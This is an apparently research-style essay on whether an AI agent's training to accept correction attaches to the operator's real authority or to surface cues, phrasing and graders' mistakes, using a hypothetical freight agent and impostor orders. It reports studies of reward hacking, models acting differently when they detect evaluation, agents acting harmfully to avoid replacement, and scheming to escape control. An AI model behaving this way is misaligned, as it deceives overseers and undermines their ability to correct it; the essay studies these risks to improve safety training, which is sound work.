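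Real correction episodes vary in task, length and wording, so their variance would not be tiny. A few impostor episodes might then only weakly affect how the agent treats the next impostor, even if it learned to handle those few correctly. The derivation covers linear networks and features of similar magnitude, and the result about speed also assumes very wide networks. But Lim and colleagues found the expected pattern in a pretrained ResNet-18, where the shortcut label was more available than the true label for both birds and faces.

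None of this work used transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested small transformers on strings of bits. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether a particular half of the positions in a string held an odd or even number of ones, and the network had to discover which positions counted. Longer strings made the feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. No single bit helps predict a parity. Checking a role is somewhat similar, because a signature or a register on its own may give no indication of whether the sender is the current operator, and the two have to be compared.

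In one experiment, each input contained five short parities that matched the label 60 percent of the time and a sixth that always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both the transformer and a simpler network reached about 99.9 percent accuracy in training. But when the sixth parity was ten bits or longer, both struggled to use it on new inputs unless the other five were only two bits each. Unlimited fresh examples helped the simpler network but often made the transformer worse. More generally, Paren found that transformers handled noisy features better than simpler networks did, but handled hard-to-extract features worse.

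On this evidence, a transformer can fail to use a perfectly reliable feature when easier, weaker ones are present, and the case for surface cues depends on this. But with two features and at least 80,000 examples, both the transformer and the simpler network learned to use the better feature. The comparison between them is loose because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Both also started untrained, while a language model has already had a lot of training in matching names in text.

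### Cheese, corners and colours

The studies of birds, clusters and parities all trained classifiers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the earliest demonstrations in reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the maze agents that Turner's team later examined, and in one version the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged that region step by step. The agent found misplaced cheese more often as the region grew, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

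How much variation an agent needs depends on the task. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the far right of each level learned to run to the right. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coin over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a test in which neither feature was a location. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape had both accompanied every reward, as Pike's role and her phrasing did. The agent went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time. The reward didn't favour colour, so the preference must have come from the network, its training method or how the maze presents the two features.

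The maze agents also show that reinforcement can give each of two co-occurring features some influence over behavior. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five corner region, and they separately changed its tendencies to head for the cheese and for the corner. They computed a cheese vector by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Removing this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to head there, and doing both at once produced both effects.

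The vectors gave only partial control over the network, since adding the cheese vector or removing the corner vector did little. Removing the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the team may have blocked the network's detection of cheese rather than its tendency to seek it. Similarly, researchers who removed a direction for role from a language model and saw deference fall would not know whether they had blocked the model's detection of the role or its tendency to defer to it.

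This network's training also differed from Pike's episodes in that the cheese moved around within its corner region, so the agent could finish a maze quickly only by locating the cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, with regions from one to 15 squares across. Mini and colleagues report that the two networks with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area.

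Pike's episodes are like the one-square region, because phrasing coincides exactly with role. If the maze results carry over, the freight company should worry that deference attaches only partly to role, or not at all. The results would also suggest that slightly varying the phrasing of genuine orders could give role some influence, even before anyone adds an impostor.

### When role is easy for a pretrained model to extract

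The strongest reply to this argument is that the maze agents learned from scratch, while language models are pretrained. If pretraining has already made the corrector's role easy for a language model to extract, deference may attach to the role rather than to surface cues.

If the availabilities in the worked example are reversed, to 3 for role and 1 for phrasing, training on ordinary orders gives role an influence of 3.6 and phrasing 0.4. The agent then obeys Pike's hesitant message 97 percent of the time without any contrast episodes. But it also obeys the impostor 60 percent of the time, because nothing in training has counted against phrasing. The reply therefore removes the developer's need for case A but not for case B.

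The experiment closest to the freight agent's training supports the premise that ease of extraction after pretraining matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. A target feature in the prompt determined whether a positive or a negative continuation earned the reward, and a spurious feature accompanied it. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review". The team measured each feature's extractability by how compactly a simple classifier could encode its presence, given the pretrained model's representation of the prompt.

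When no training prompts separated the two features, models did better on test prompts that separated them if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. The easiest target needed no separating examples in training. For three harder targets, these examples had to make up 1 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent of the training data before the model stopped responding to the spurious feature when it appeared alone. The hardest target involved counting spaces. A developer cannot know how hard an operator's authority is to extract without measuring it in the specific model, which researchers have begun to do.

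All of the separating prompts, like case B, contained the spurious feature without the target. The models learned from them to ignore the spurious feature, but in most tasks they did not reliably learn to respond to the target alone, as case A requires. On the space-counting task, heavy use of these prompts even made the model respond to ordinary prompts as though the target were absent. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a separate response for each combination of features they had seen. The linear model cannot do this, because role adds the same amount to its score whatever the phrasing. An agent trained only on impostors might therefore learn to refuse them without learning to obey Pike when she hesitates, or even start to ignore her normal orders.

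A model can also represent a feature long before it tends to rely on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words. They compared these with the published version, which had seen about 30 billion. They taught the models to classify sentences in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature gave the same answer. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features disagreed.

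Models with little pretraining represented the grammatical features but still relied on the surface ones. Only the published version favoured the grammatical features with any regularity, and it needed few or no examples that separated the two kinds of feature to do so reliably.

The trend that Warstadt and colleagues found supports the reply, since developers now pretrain models on far more than 30 billion words. It is less clear that the trend extends to role. Grammar shapes every sentence in the pretraining text, and a model that doesn't use it predicts that text badly, but the freight company's register appears nowhere in the text.

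Correction training may also weaken any initial advantage the corrector's role has over surface cues. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that networks suppress features they don't use for classification, sometimes even features that predict the label perfectly, although researchers can often still partly recover them. This effect may not carry over to language models, because those networks were image classifiers, and a language model that keeps predicting text has other uses for the idea of authority. If it does, training on thousands of ordinary stop orders in standard wording would make role harder to extract than it was after pretraining, and later contrast episodes would have more to undo. That is a reason to mix in contrast episodes from the beginning.

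## The case that deference attaches to what the agent was thinking and learned first

A network can easily extract phrasing, but phrasing may still get little credit for a reward. The agent might have been attending to something else when the reward came, or it might already have learned to comply because of another feature, in which case phrasing would add nothing. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI would acquire its motives, discusses both possibilities in an account of credit assignment last revised in January 2026.

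### The thought that is active when the reward comes

In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain learns a model of the world and produces thoughts, meaning everything a person is attending to, planning or remembering at a given moment. Another part, which is innate, sends signals such as pain, sweetness and a general sense that things are going well. Predictors take the current thought as input and learn to anticipate these signals. When a signal differs from the prediction, a correction much like a gradient step changes how the predictors respond to the concepts in that thought. As a first approximation, he writes, "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit."

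Credit can therefore go to something that didn't cause the reward. Someone who wins a prize, for example, may credit hard work or a pair of lucky underwear. If the freight agent worked this way, the effect of rewarding it for stopping on Helen Pike's order would depend on what it was thinking at the time. The concept of the operator would gain value if the agent was thinking "the operator wants this stopped", while the concept of firmness would gain value if it was thinking "another firm order". If it was thinking "at last, this schedule is over", it would learn to like abandoning work, and it would look just as obedient until someone ordered it to carry on.

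One shard theorist describes an everyday version, in which a friend named John compliments the theorist's essay. By default, the theorist would attribute the pleasure to John's approval and become more inclined to seek approval from John and others. The theorist instead tries to focus on what earned the compliment, such as having stopped months earlier to question a confusing claim, in the hope that the pleasure will strengthen that habit. The theorist admits to doing this on a hunch, without a tight argument that it works.

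One of Byrnes's qualifications to his rule is that some links form more easily than others. Rats readily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they don't readily learn to feel sick at a sound or freeze at a taste. He suggests that the brain's predictor of nausea may receive input about taste and none about sound, so it can't learn to link sounds with nausea. A developer could copy this arrangement by using a separate component to decide whether to defer and giving it only the result of the signature check, so that it could never learn to respond to tone. An ordinary language model has no such separation, because each step can draw on the whole conversation.

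Timing also affects what gets the credit. Someone who is thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back does not usually come to dread the programme. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain mostly turns its attention to the blow before it assigns credit. With nausea, the brain assigns credit to tastes from a few hours earlier, apparently because the neurons that responded to a taste stay marked for hours. The freight agent judges who sent the message, stops, lists the changed files and waits before the grader scores it. A learner with a short memory would give most of the credit to the listing and waiting. Language-model training commonly applies the score to the whole response, so the judgement about the sender can still get credit.

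Byrnes also describes a "Finders Keepers" rule, in which the first good predictor of a signal stays in place unless a better one comes along. Once the brain can predict the signal accurately, the error disappears and it stops assigning credit. He thinks this is related to blocking, an effect from animal psychology that resembles the "job security" of Turner's diamond concept.

### How blocking would divide the credit

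Leon Kamin reported blocking in 1969. He paired a noise with a shock until rats feared the noise, then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, although rats that had skipped the first stage did fear it. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained the result with a rule in which surprise drives learning:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

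Vᵢ is the strength of cue i, αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present. The same error updates every cue present, so a new cue gains almost no strength when the others already predict the outcome.

Suppose the cues are phrasing and role, the outcome is the reward for complying, and λ is 1. Early training with phrasing alone raises its associative strength to 0.95. The two cues then appear together with equal learning rates, so they split the remaining error of 0.05 equally, and phrasing ends at 0.975 and role at 0.025. If the developer trains role first, these values are reversed.

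*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) gives the general formula for cues that do not overlap. After n trials with one cue alone at learning rate α, a second cue gains only (1 − α)ⁿ of the strength it would otherwise have gained, however long the two then appear together. At a learning rate of 0.1, 28 trials with the first cue alone reduce the second cue's gain to about 5 percent of what it would have been. Qiao applies the formula to associations that certain models form while reading a prompt, but it holds for any system that follows the same learning rule.

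A model could easily learn to respond to phrasing first. Developers often teach a language model to follow instructions before they teach it when to accept correction, and during that earlier training, obeying a direct command from almost anyone can earn a reward. By the time the model receives its first order to stop, it may already comply because the message sounds like an instruction.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule overstates the effect for an agent that complies with some probability. In the logistic model of Pike's episode, that probability never quite reaches 100 percent, so some error always remains and the later feature keeps slowly gaining weight. Suppose the developer trains one feature alone until the agent complies 95 percent of the time, which takes a weight of 2.94. The developer then adds the later feature and trains both until compliance reaches 98 percent, which takes a total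 weight of 3.89. The two features split the increase equally, so the later feature gets 0.47.

| Training order | Rescorla-Wagner strength of phrasing | Rescorla-Wagner strength of role | Logistic agent accepts case A (Pike, hesitant) | Logistic agent accepts case B (impostor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing first, then both | 0.975 | 0.025 | 62% | 97% |
| Both from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
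| Role first, then both | 0.025 | 0.975 | 97% | 62% |

Training the agent to recognize the corrector's role first, for instance on genuine orders in widely varied wording, makes it dependable when Pike hesitates. The developer would still need contrast episodes with impostors, as when the role is easy to extract.

How hard a blocked attachment is to repair depends on why blocking happens. *PALMS* (2026), which presents software for simulating theories of conditioning, compares the Rescorla-Wagner explanation with one by Nicholas Mackintosh, who proposed that animals stop attending to redundant cues. If Rescorla and Wagner are right, the agent would learn about role at the normal rate as soon as a contrast episode produced an error. If Mackintosh is right, the agent would have learned to ignore role, and contrast episodes would work slowly at first. According to *The geometry of learning*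 (2016), a 1971 experiment by Mackintosh and Turner ruled out the explanation based on lack of surprise.

Gradient descent in a multilayer network can behave somewhat as Mackintosh described. If a feature's influence is the product of two weights, one that extracts it and one that uses it, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. So when later layers barely use a feature, earlier layers improve only slowly at extracting it.

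Blocking is also less dependable in animals than its reputation suggests. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 rodent experiments that failed to produce it, though they did not doubt that the effect exists. Soto (2018) replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that existing theories already predict that blocking should fail when both cues reach the animal through the same sense. Maes's team acknowledged in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that ten of the 15 experiments used such cues. A signature and a stop order both reach the freight agent as text, but the analogy between text and an animal's sense is weak.

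Even when an animal shows blocking, it may have learned more than its behavior reveals. In the rat experiments in *Blocking as a retrieval failure*, a tone had blocked fear of a light, but a reminder before the test, which could be exposure to the shock, the light or the apparatus, partly reversed the blocking.

### Order effects in trained agents

Developers know a network's learning rule, so experiments on networks are a better guide here than experiments on rats. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Twelve agents learned a single goal. Another 96 learned one goal and then a second, with three million training steps for each. The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded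 which object it reached first.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature's value, and the new goal's other feature gained much less value than it would have without the shared one, as blocking predicts. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

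Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a model, partly inspired by Rescorla's work, that tracks a few hidden values through training. They interpret its learning as a series of projections, in which each stage moves the values to the nearest point that satisfies the current goal. Likewise, in the phrasing example, the values start at 0.95 for phrasing and 0 for role, and the nearest point at which they add up to 1 is 0.975 for phrasing and 0.025 for role.

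The same arithmetic suggests that an order from Pike's old login would keep most of its strength after the freight company trains on her successor. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, Pike's episodes give each of the five features a strength of 0.2. When the successor takes over, role, channel, phrasing and tone already supply 0.8. The missing 0.2 is split equally among those four and the successor's name, so each gains only 0.04. Pike's own name keeps its 0.2 because it is absent from the new episodes. If she later sends an order through her old login, the channel, phrasing, tone and name add up to 0.92, compared with 1 for a genuine order from her successor.

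These small agents learned from images, and their goals were objects. A language model's early training includes pretraining, and the model can write down its reasons before it acts.

### Whether written reasons shift the attachment

When a language model reasons in writing, the reasoning is part of the output that training reinforces. For a prompt x and a sampled response made of tokens y₁ to y_T (words or word fragments), a basic policy-gradient method changes the network's weights by

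α A Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gave each token and A is the reward minus the reward expected. Every token in the response gets the same A, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the final action. The gradient reaches each weight that affected the probability of any of them.

Byrnes's rule therefore applies only loosely to the freight agent. A person attends to only a little at a time, whereas the agent can respond to Pike's name, signature and tone at once. Even if it writes "the operator has asked me to stop", Pike's phrasing may have helped produce that sentence, and if so, the update will strengthen the influence of phrasing too.

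The reasoning in training examples can still change what a model learns, even when every final answer is correct. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They used a system prompt to encourage it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and it did so 28 percent of the time. They then discarded those solutions and trained the model only on honest ones, without the system prompt. After training, the model cheated more often than before. When they kept the prompt in during training, it cheated less.

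About half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and in 32 percent the reasoning stated an intention to pass them. Azarbal and colleagues concluded that training had reinforced this focus on the tests along with the honest answers. Several other models also cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it, so the cause was not solely a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. The experiment used 146 examples and trained models to imitate selected answers rather than using full reinforcement learning. It also did not train any models on the answers with the reasoning removed, which would show how much the reasoning contributed.

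Turner took the result as support for his view that training reinforces the computations behind an action. A commenter replied in *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* that the experiment showed only that what a model writes on the way to an answer affects how it generalises. The commenter argued that training might reinforce a different computation from the one that first produced those words, because the gradient reinforces whatever makes the same words easiest to produce. The commenter still thought Turner's broader claim was largely true.

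The objection matters a great deal for deference, because how often an agent obeys impostors depends on how it decides that an order is authorised. Suppose the freight agent always writes "authorised" or "not authorised" before acting, and complies 98 percent of the time after the first and 5 percent after the second. If it compares the signature with the register and mistakes 5 percent of impostors for operators, it obeys about 10 percent of them. But if every training episode came from Pike, the agent could have learned to write "authorised" whenever an order sounds standard. An agent that does this for 97 percent of impostors obeys about 95 percent of them, nearly always after writing "authorised".

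Reasoning that names the corrector's authority ties the final action to a written judgement, but that judgement could still depend on either the corrector's role or surface cues. Contrast episodes can settle which it is if their reasoning records failed checks as well as successful ones. A grader who rewards only the final action would not notice the difference in Pike's ordinary episodes.

### Reasons supplied before or during training

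A reason in the prompt can have the opposite effect to a reason in the response. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that prompt, though it still often used capitals. The team suggests that the instruction made Spanish less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This closely resembles blocking, with the prompt as the cue that already predicts the outcome.

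In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" kept the model from learning Spanish about as well as the direct instruction had, so what it learned in the second stage depended on an association from the first. "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing capitals.

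A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly a prompt elicited a trait before training, the less training increased it. Its measurements also predicted that training would reduce the trait when the prompt elicited more of it than the training answers contained. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same property, since its error term turns negative when the summed associative strength exceeds λ.

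Suppose the freight company trains its agent with the line "Always accept corrections from the current operator" in every prompt. By analogy, the agent could learn to defer largely because of that line, and so defer less when a later prompt omits it. The results of Azarbal and colleagues suggest using the line to generate episodes in which the agent checks authority, then removing it before training on them. Neither group studied deference, and Tan and colleagues used only supervised training, in which the developer supplies the answers.

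Developers can also teach reasons before any demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by support for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

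The team also tested agents that discover they may be replaced and could act harmfully to prevent it. Training on documents explaining why an AI should accept replacement, then on demonstrations in ordinary conversations, reduced harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. This test is closer to a correction event than the cheese example is, but it measures resistance to replacement, and an agent could stop resisting without distinguishing an operator from an impostor.

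Explaining the rules also affected how models applied them. With rules alone, one model misused its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. Adding reasons for the rules cut this to 2 percent, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12 percent. An agent that knows only "obey the operator" might similarly persuade itself that Pike still counts as an operator.

The effects of early training do not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, which was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well or badly before its training in reasoning. The documents affected its answers to questions resembling them, but in tests where it acted as an agent, its average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither set.

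The later training in that experiment rewarded mathematics, coding and related reasoning, and included no safety training. Li and colleagues, by contrast, followed their documents with demonstrations of the behaviour those documents explained. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), which adapts their method to Gemini 3 Flash, likewise found that training on demonstration chats instilled the traits robustly. Blocking would predict such a difference, because an early association can prevent a rival from forming only in episodes where it already helps produce the rewarded behaviour.

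The cheese design would adapt easily to the freight company. One copy of the agent would read documents explaining that it stops for Pike because she holds the operator's office, and another would read that it stops because she knows the system best. Both would then train on the same episodes with Pike. If the documents determined what the deference attached to, then after the handover the first copy would obey Pike's successor and refuse Pike, while the second would still obey Pike.

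## The case that deference attaches to the grading process

The contrast episodes described so far rely on a grader who knows who holds the operator's role. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised the problem of labelling errors in the comments on Turner's diamond essay. He argued that if the agent internally represents how people label its behaviour, that representation fits every reward, including those given in error. Training strengthens the intended concept less because it fits only the correct rewards. Wentworth allowed that someone might label diamonds perfectly, but he thought it obvious that labellers would make mistakes about corrigibility.

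### Fifty wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose the freight company trains its agent on 800 genuine orders and 200 orders from impostors. Graders catch 150 of the impostors' orders and reward the agent for refusing them. The other 50 fool the graders, who reward the agent for accepting them along with the genuine orders. An agent that obeys only people who are authorised would then give the rewarded response in 950 episodes, while an agent that obeys anyone who looks authorised to a grader would give it in all 1,000.

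To see how much those 50 episodes matter, give each concept the value +1 when it applies and −1 when it doesn't. Let R be the weight on "is authorised" and G the weight on "looks authorised to a grader". The agent accepts with probability σ(R + G) when both apply and σ(G − R) when an impostor would fool a grader. The 950 correctly labelled episodes push up R + G, and the 50 others push up G − R. If both weights start at zero, the developer supplies the rewarded response and the learning rate is 0.1, then after n passes through the data

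s + eˢ = 1 + 190n and d + eᵈ = 1 + 10n,

where s is R + G, d is G − R, and the formulas treat the many small updates as continuous.

After one pass, R is about 1.5 and G about 3.7. The agent accepts over 99 percent of genuine orders and refuses over 99 percent of the impostors a grader would catch, so it looks excellent to the graders. But it also accepts 90 percent of the impostors they would miss, and 99 percent after ten passes. Over those passes G keeps growing, while R hardly moves because it levels off near ½ ln(950/50), or 1.47.

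Reducing the number of labelling mistakes has a limited effect. With a single wrong label in the thousand, the agent still accepts 52 percent of convincing impostors after one pass, because almost nothing in the data separates the two concepts. The company has to add convincing impostors with correct labels, which it can do by writing the episodes itself. If it adds 150 of these to the 50 mislabelled ones, the agent eventually accepts 25 percent of convincing impostors, which matches the share of them that are mislabelled. To reduce that to 2 percent, the company would have to add 2,450 instead of 150.

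Case B, the impostor with a stolen login, therefore has two versions, depending on whether a grader would check his signature. The table also includes a genuine stop order from Helen Pike that nobody will grade.

| What drives acceptance | Impostor a grader would miss | Impostor a grader would catch | Genuine order nobody grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrector's role | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
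| Looking authorised to a grader | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Earning the reward itself | Accepts | Refuses | Unclear |

An agent in the second row can judge how an order would look to a grader even when no grader is present, so it still stops for Pike. An agent in the third row has lost its reason to stop. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, calls this situation ambiguous. They guess that such an agent would act as though it might still be in training, in which case it would probably stop for Pike too.

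### Whether an agent would learn the mistakes

Turner replied that when reinforcement learning began, his agent would have no concept of being labelled, so reward would strengthen rules about diamonds instead. Another commenter pointed out that people rarely end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuitry, and that they learn it exists from neuroscience rather than from being rewarded. The commenter also thought that networks would be more likely to memorise exceptions to a simple rule than to find a complicated rule that covers them.

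Wentworth partly accepted this, but answered that the agent needs only a simple pattern in the errors. He mentioned a system that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it looked to human judges as if it were grasping the ball. If the freight company's graders tend to miss impostors who quote a valid ticket number, the agent can match every reward with the rule "authorised, or quotes a ticket number", without thinking about graders at all. Wentworth also denied that the intended rule starts with much of an advantage. "Approach diamonds" already combines several concepts, and "accept correction from whoever currently holds authority over me" combines more.

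Turner's other reply was that an occasional false reward would slightly strengthen some incidental routine, such as turning round near a wall, and leave the main value intact. This seems right if the 50 mistakes have nothing in common, but wrong if 40 of them involve ticket numbers. The company should therefore look for patterns in its graders' errors as well as count them.

Wentworth and Turner also guessed differently about how much influence a better fit would bring. Wentworth expected a concept's weight to grow exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly. Over 1,000 episodes, a concept that is always right would then beat one that is right 95 percent of the time by about 286 bits, a factor of 2²⁸⁶, enough to outweigh almost any head start. Turner guessed that influence would be linear in the proportion of errors, so 5 percent wrong labels would do modest damage. Wentworth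 later said the exponential form was not essential to his argument. In the logistic example, the grader concept ends the first pass with about two and a half times the weight of the role concept, which fits neither guess.

Blocking offers a further defence, but only in episodes where role gives the rewarded answer. In those episodes, an agent that already defers on the basis of role leaves little error for a later grader concept to explain. Suppose training with correct labels has raised R to 3.89 while G is still zero, so the agent gives the right response 98 percent of the time. The remaining error is 0.02 in each correctly labelled episode, or 19 in total over 950 episodes. It is 0.98 in each mislabelled episode, or 49 in total over 50 episodes. A developer who supplies the answers would therefore teach the agent more through the graders' mistakes than through their correct labels.

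The result is very different if the agent learns from rewards for its own choices, because it then accepts an impostor only about once in 50 attempts. If average updates are proportional to p(1 − p), as in the handover example, the totals become about 19 for the correct labels and 1 for the wrong ones. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly observe that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some cheats that would have earned them more reward.

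The blocking argument and Turner's first reply both hold only if deference attaches to the corrector's role before the agent has a usable concept of the grader. Turner's point about scattered errors doesn't depend on training order.

### What current models know about graders

Turner's first reply applied to an imagined robot that had never encountered a labeller, but a language model has already read about labellers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, states that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

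In 96 percent of episodes in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Both details come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

Models can also tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine frontier models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Other researchers have used simple probes to recover the distinction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relays a warning that such probes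 may be detecting the prompt's format instead, much as a probe for authority might detect confidence.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a modern agent has no concept of a grader, but weaker evidence for Wentworth's conclusion. The tests involved finished models, and a model at the start of correction training may have less situational awareness. Recognising a test is also easier than predicting which impostors would fool the person grading it, and only the latter would have helped the freight agent in the 50 mislabelled episodes.

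### Knowing about a grader and working for one

The best evidence that an agent's knowledge of graders affects its behaviour comes from Anthropic's newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts an agent to take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

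An agent that worked for graders would behave like this, and might neglect a correction it expected nobody to grade. But peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the work covers only one added sentence in one environment. That added sentence may also have helped the model understand what the task was for.

Anthropic's own audits suggest that the effect is wider. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Experiments that change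 a model's activations give more direct evidence of cause. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one in which such changes weakened test-aware behaviour and moved the model's outputs closer to those it gives in ordinary use.

Models that cheat on their tasks do not necessarily want reward, so their cheating may not settle the question. In a later essay, Turner argued that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. In reward optimisation, an agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

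Turner also warned against inferring a model's motive from its written reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AIs talk in its pretraining text. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. So even a freight agent that wrote "the grader will want me to stop" might be deferring to Pike's role.

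None of this answers Wentworth's complaint, because an agent that obeys any impostor who would fool a grader is gaming a specification and need not care about the reward signal. Turner later described the complaint as being about specification gaming. Low rates of tampering are evidence against the third row of the table but provide little evidence about the second.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

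Steven Byrnes examines a version of the problem that would remain even if graders made no mistakes. He calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an observer could see, meaning the agent's actions and the state of the world. The freight company's reward is behaviourist. Its grader sees that the agent stopped and listed its files, and would give the same score whether the agent recognised Pike's authority or was merely performing obedience.

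Byrnes explored the question through a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist argues that if an agent earns reward for saying something it believes, it will sooner or later say something it believes with 95 percent confidence and earn the same reward, then 90 percent, and so on. Over many episodes, it comes to value the act regardless of the motive. Labelling errors make this worse by showing the agent cases where helpfulness and reward differ. The optimist replies that the true source of reward is usually hidden when the agent acts, so more visible features of the situation acquire value too. If a device secretly gave someone a jolt of pleasure whenever they looked at wispy clouds, they would come to like looking at them, and would not stop liking it as soon as they learned about the device.

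Byrnes sided with the pessimist and expects behaviourist rewards to produce scheming, in which an AI pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. His conclusion is about a future AI that learns as the brain does, and he finds the danger less obvious for language models trained on human ratings, because most of their inclinations come from imitating text.

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a more general way to compare the possible motives. In their model, which treats an AI as a mixture of patterns much like shards, a motive is fit to the extent that pursuing it leads training to increase its influence. In the freight company's data, deferring to role earns 950 rewards, so the motive its developers intended is not the fittest. Three kinds of motive could earn all 1,000:

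- An agent could seek reward, or something close to it.
- It could be a schemer that wants something else and accepts corrections so that it stays in service.
- It could have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as deferring to role except when a message quotes a ticket number.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare fitness to the evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which has to be combined with a prior to make a prediction. Pretraining and a published rulebook might make deference to the right people so prominent that it survives a 5 percent disadvantage in fitness. They concede that their model would help little if each stage of training depends heavily on the one before, as blocking implies. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

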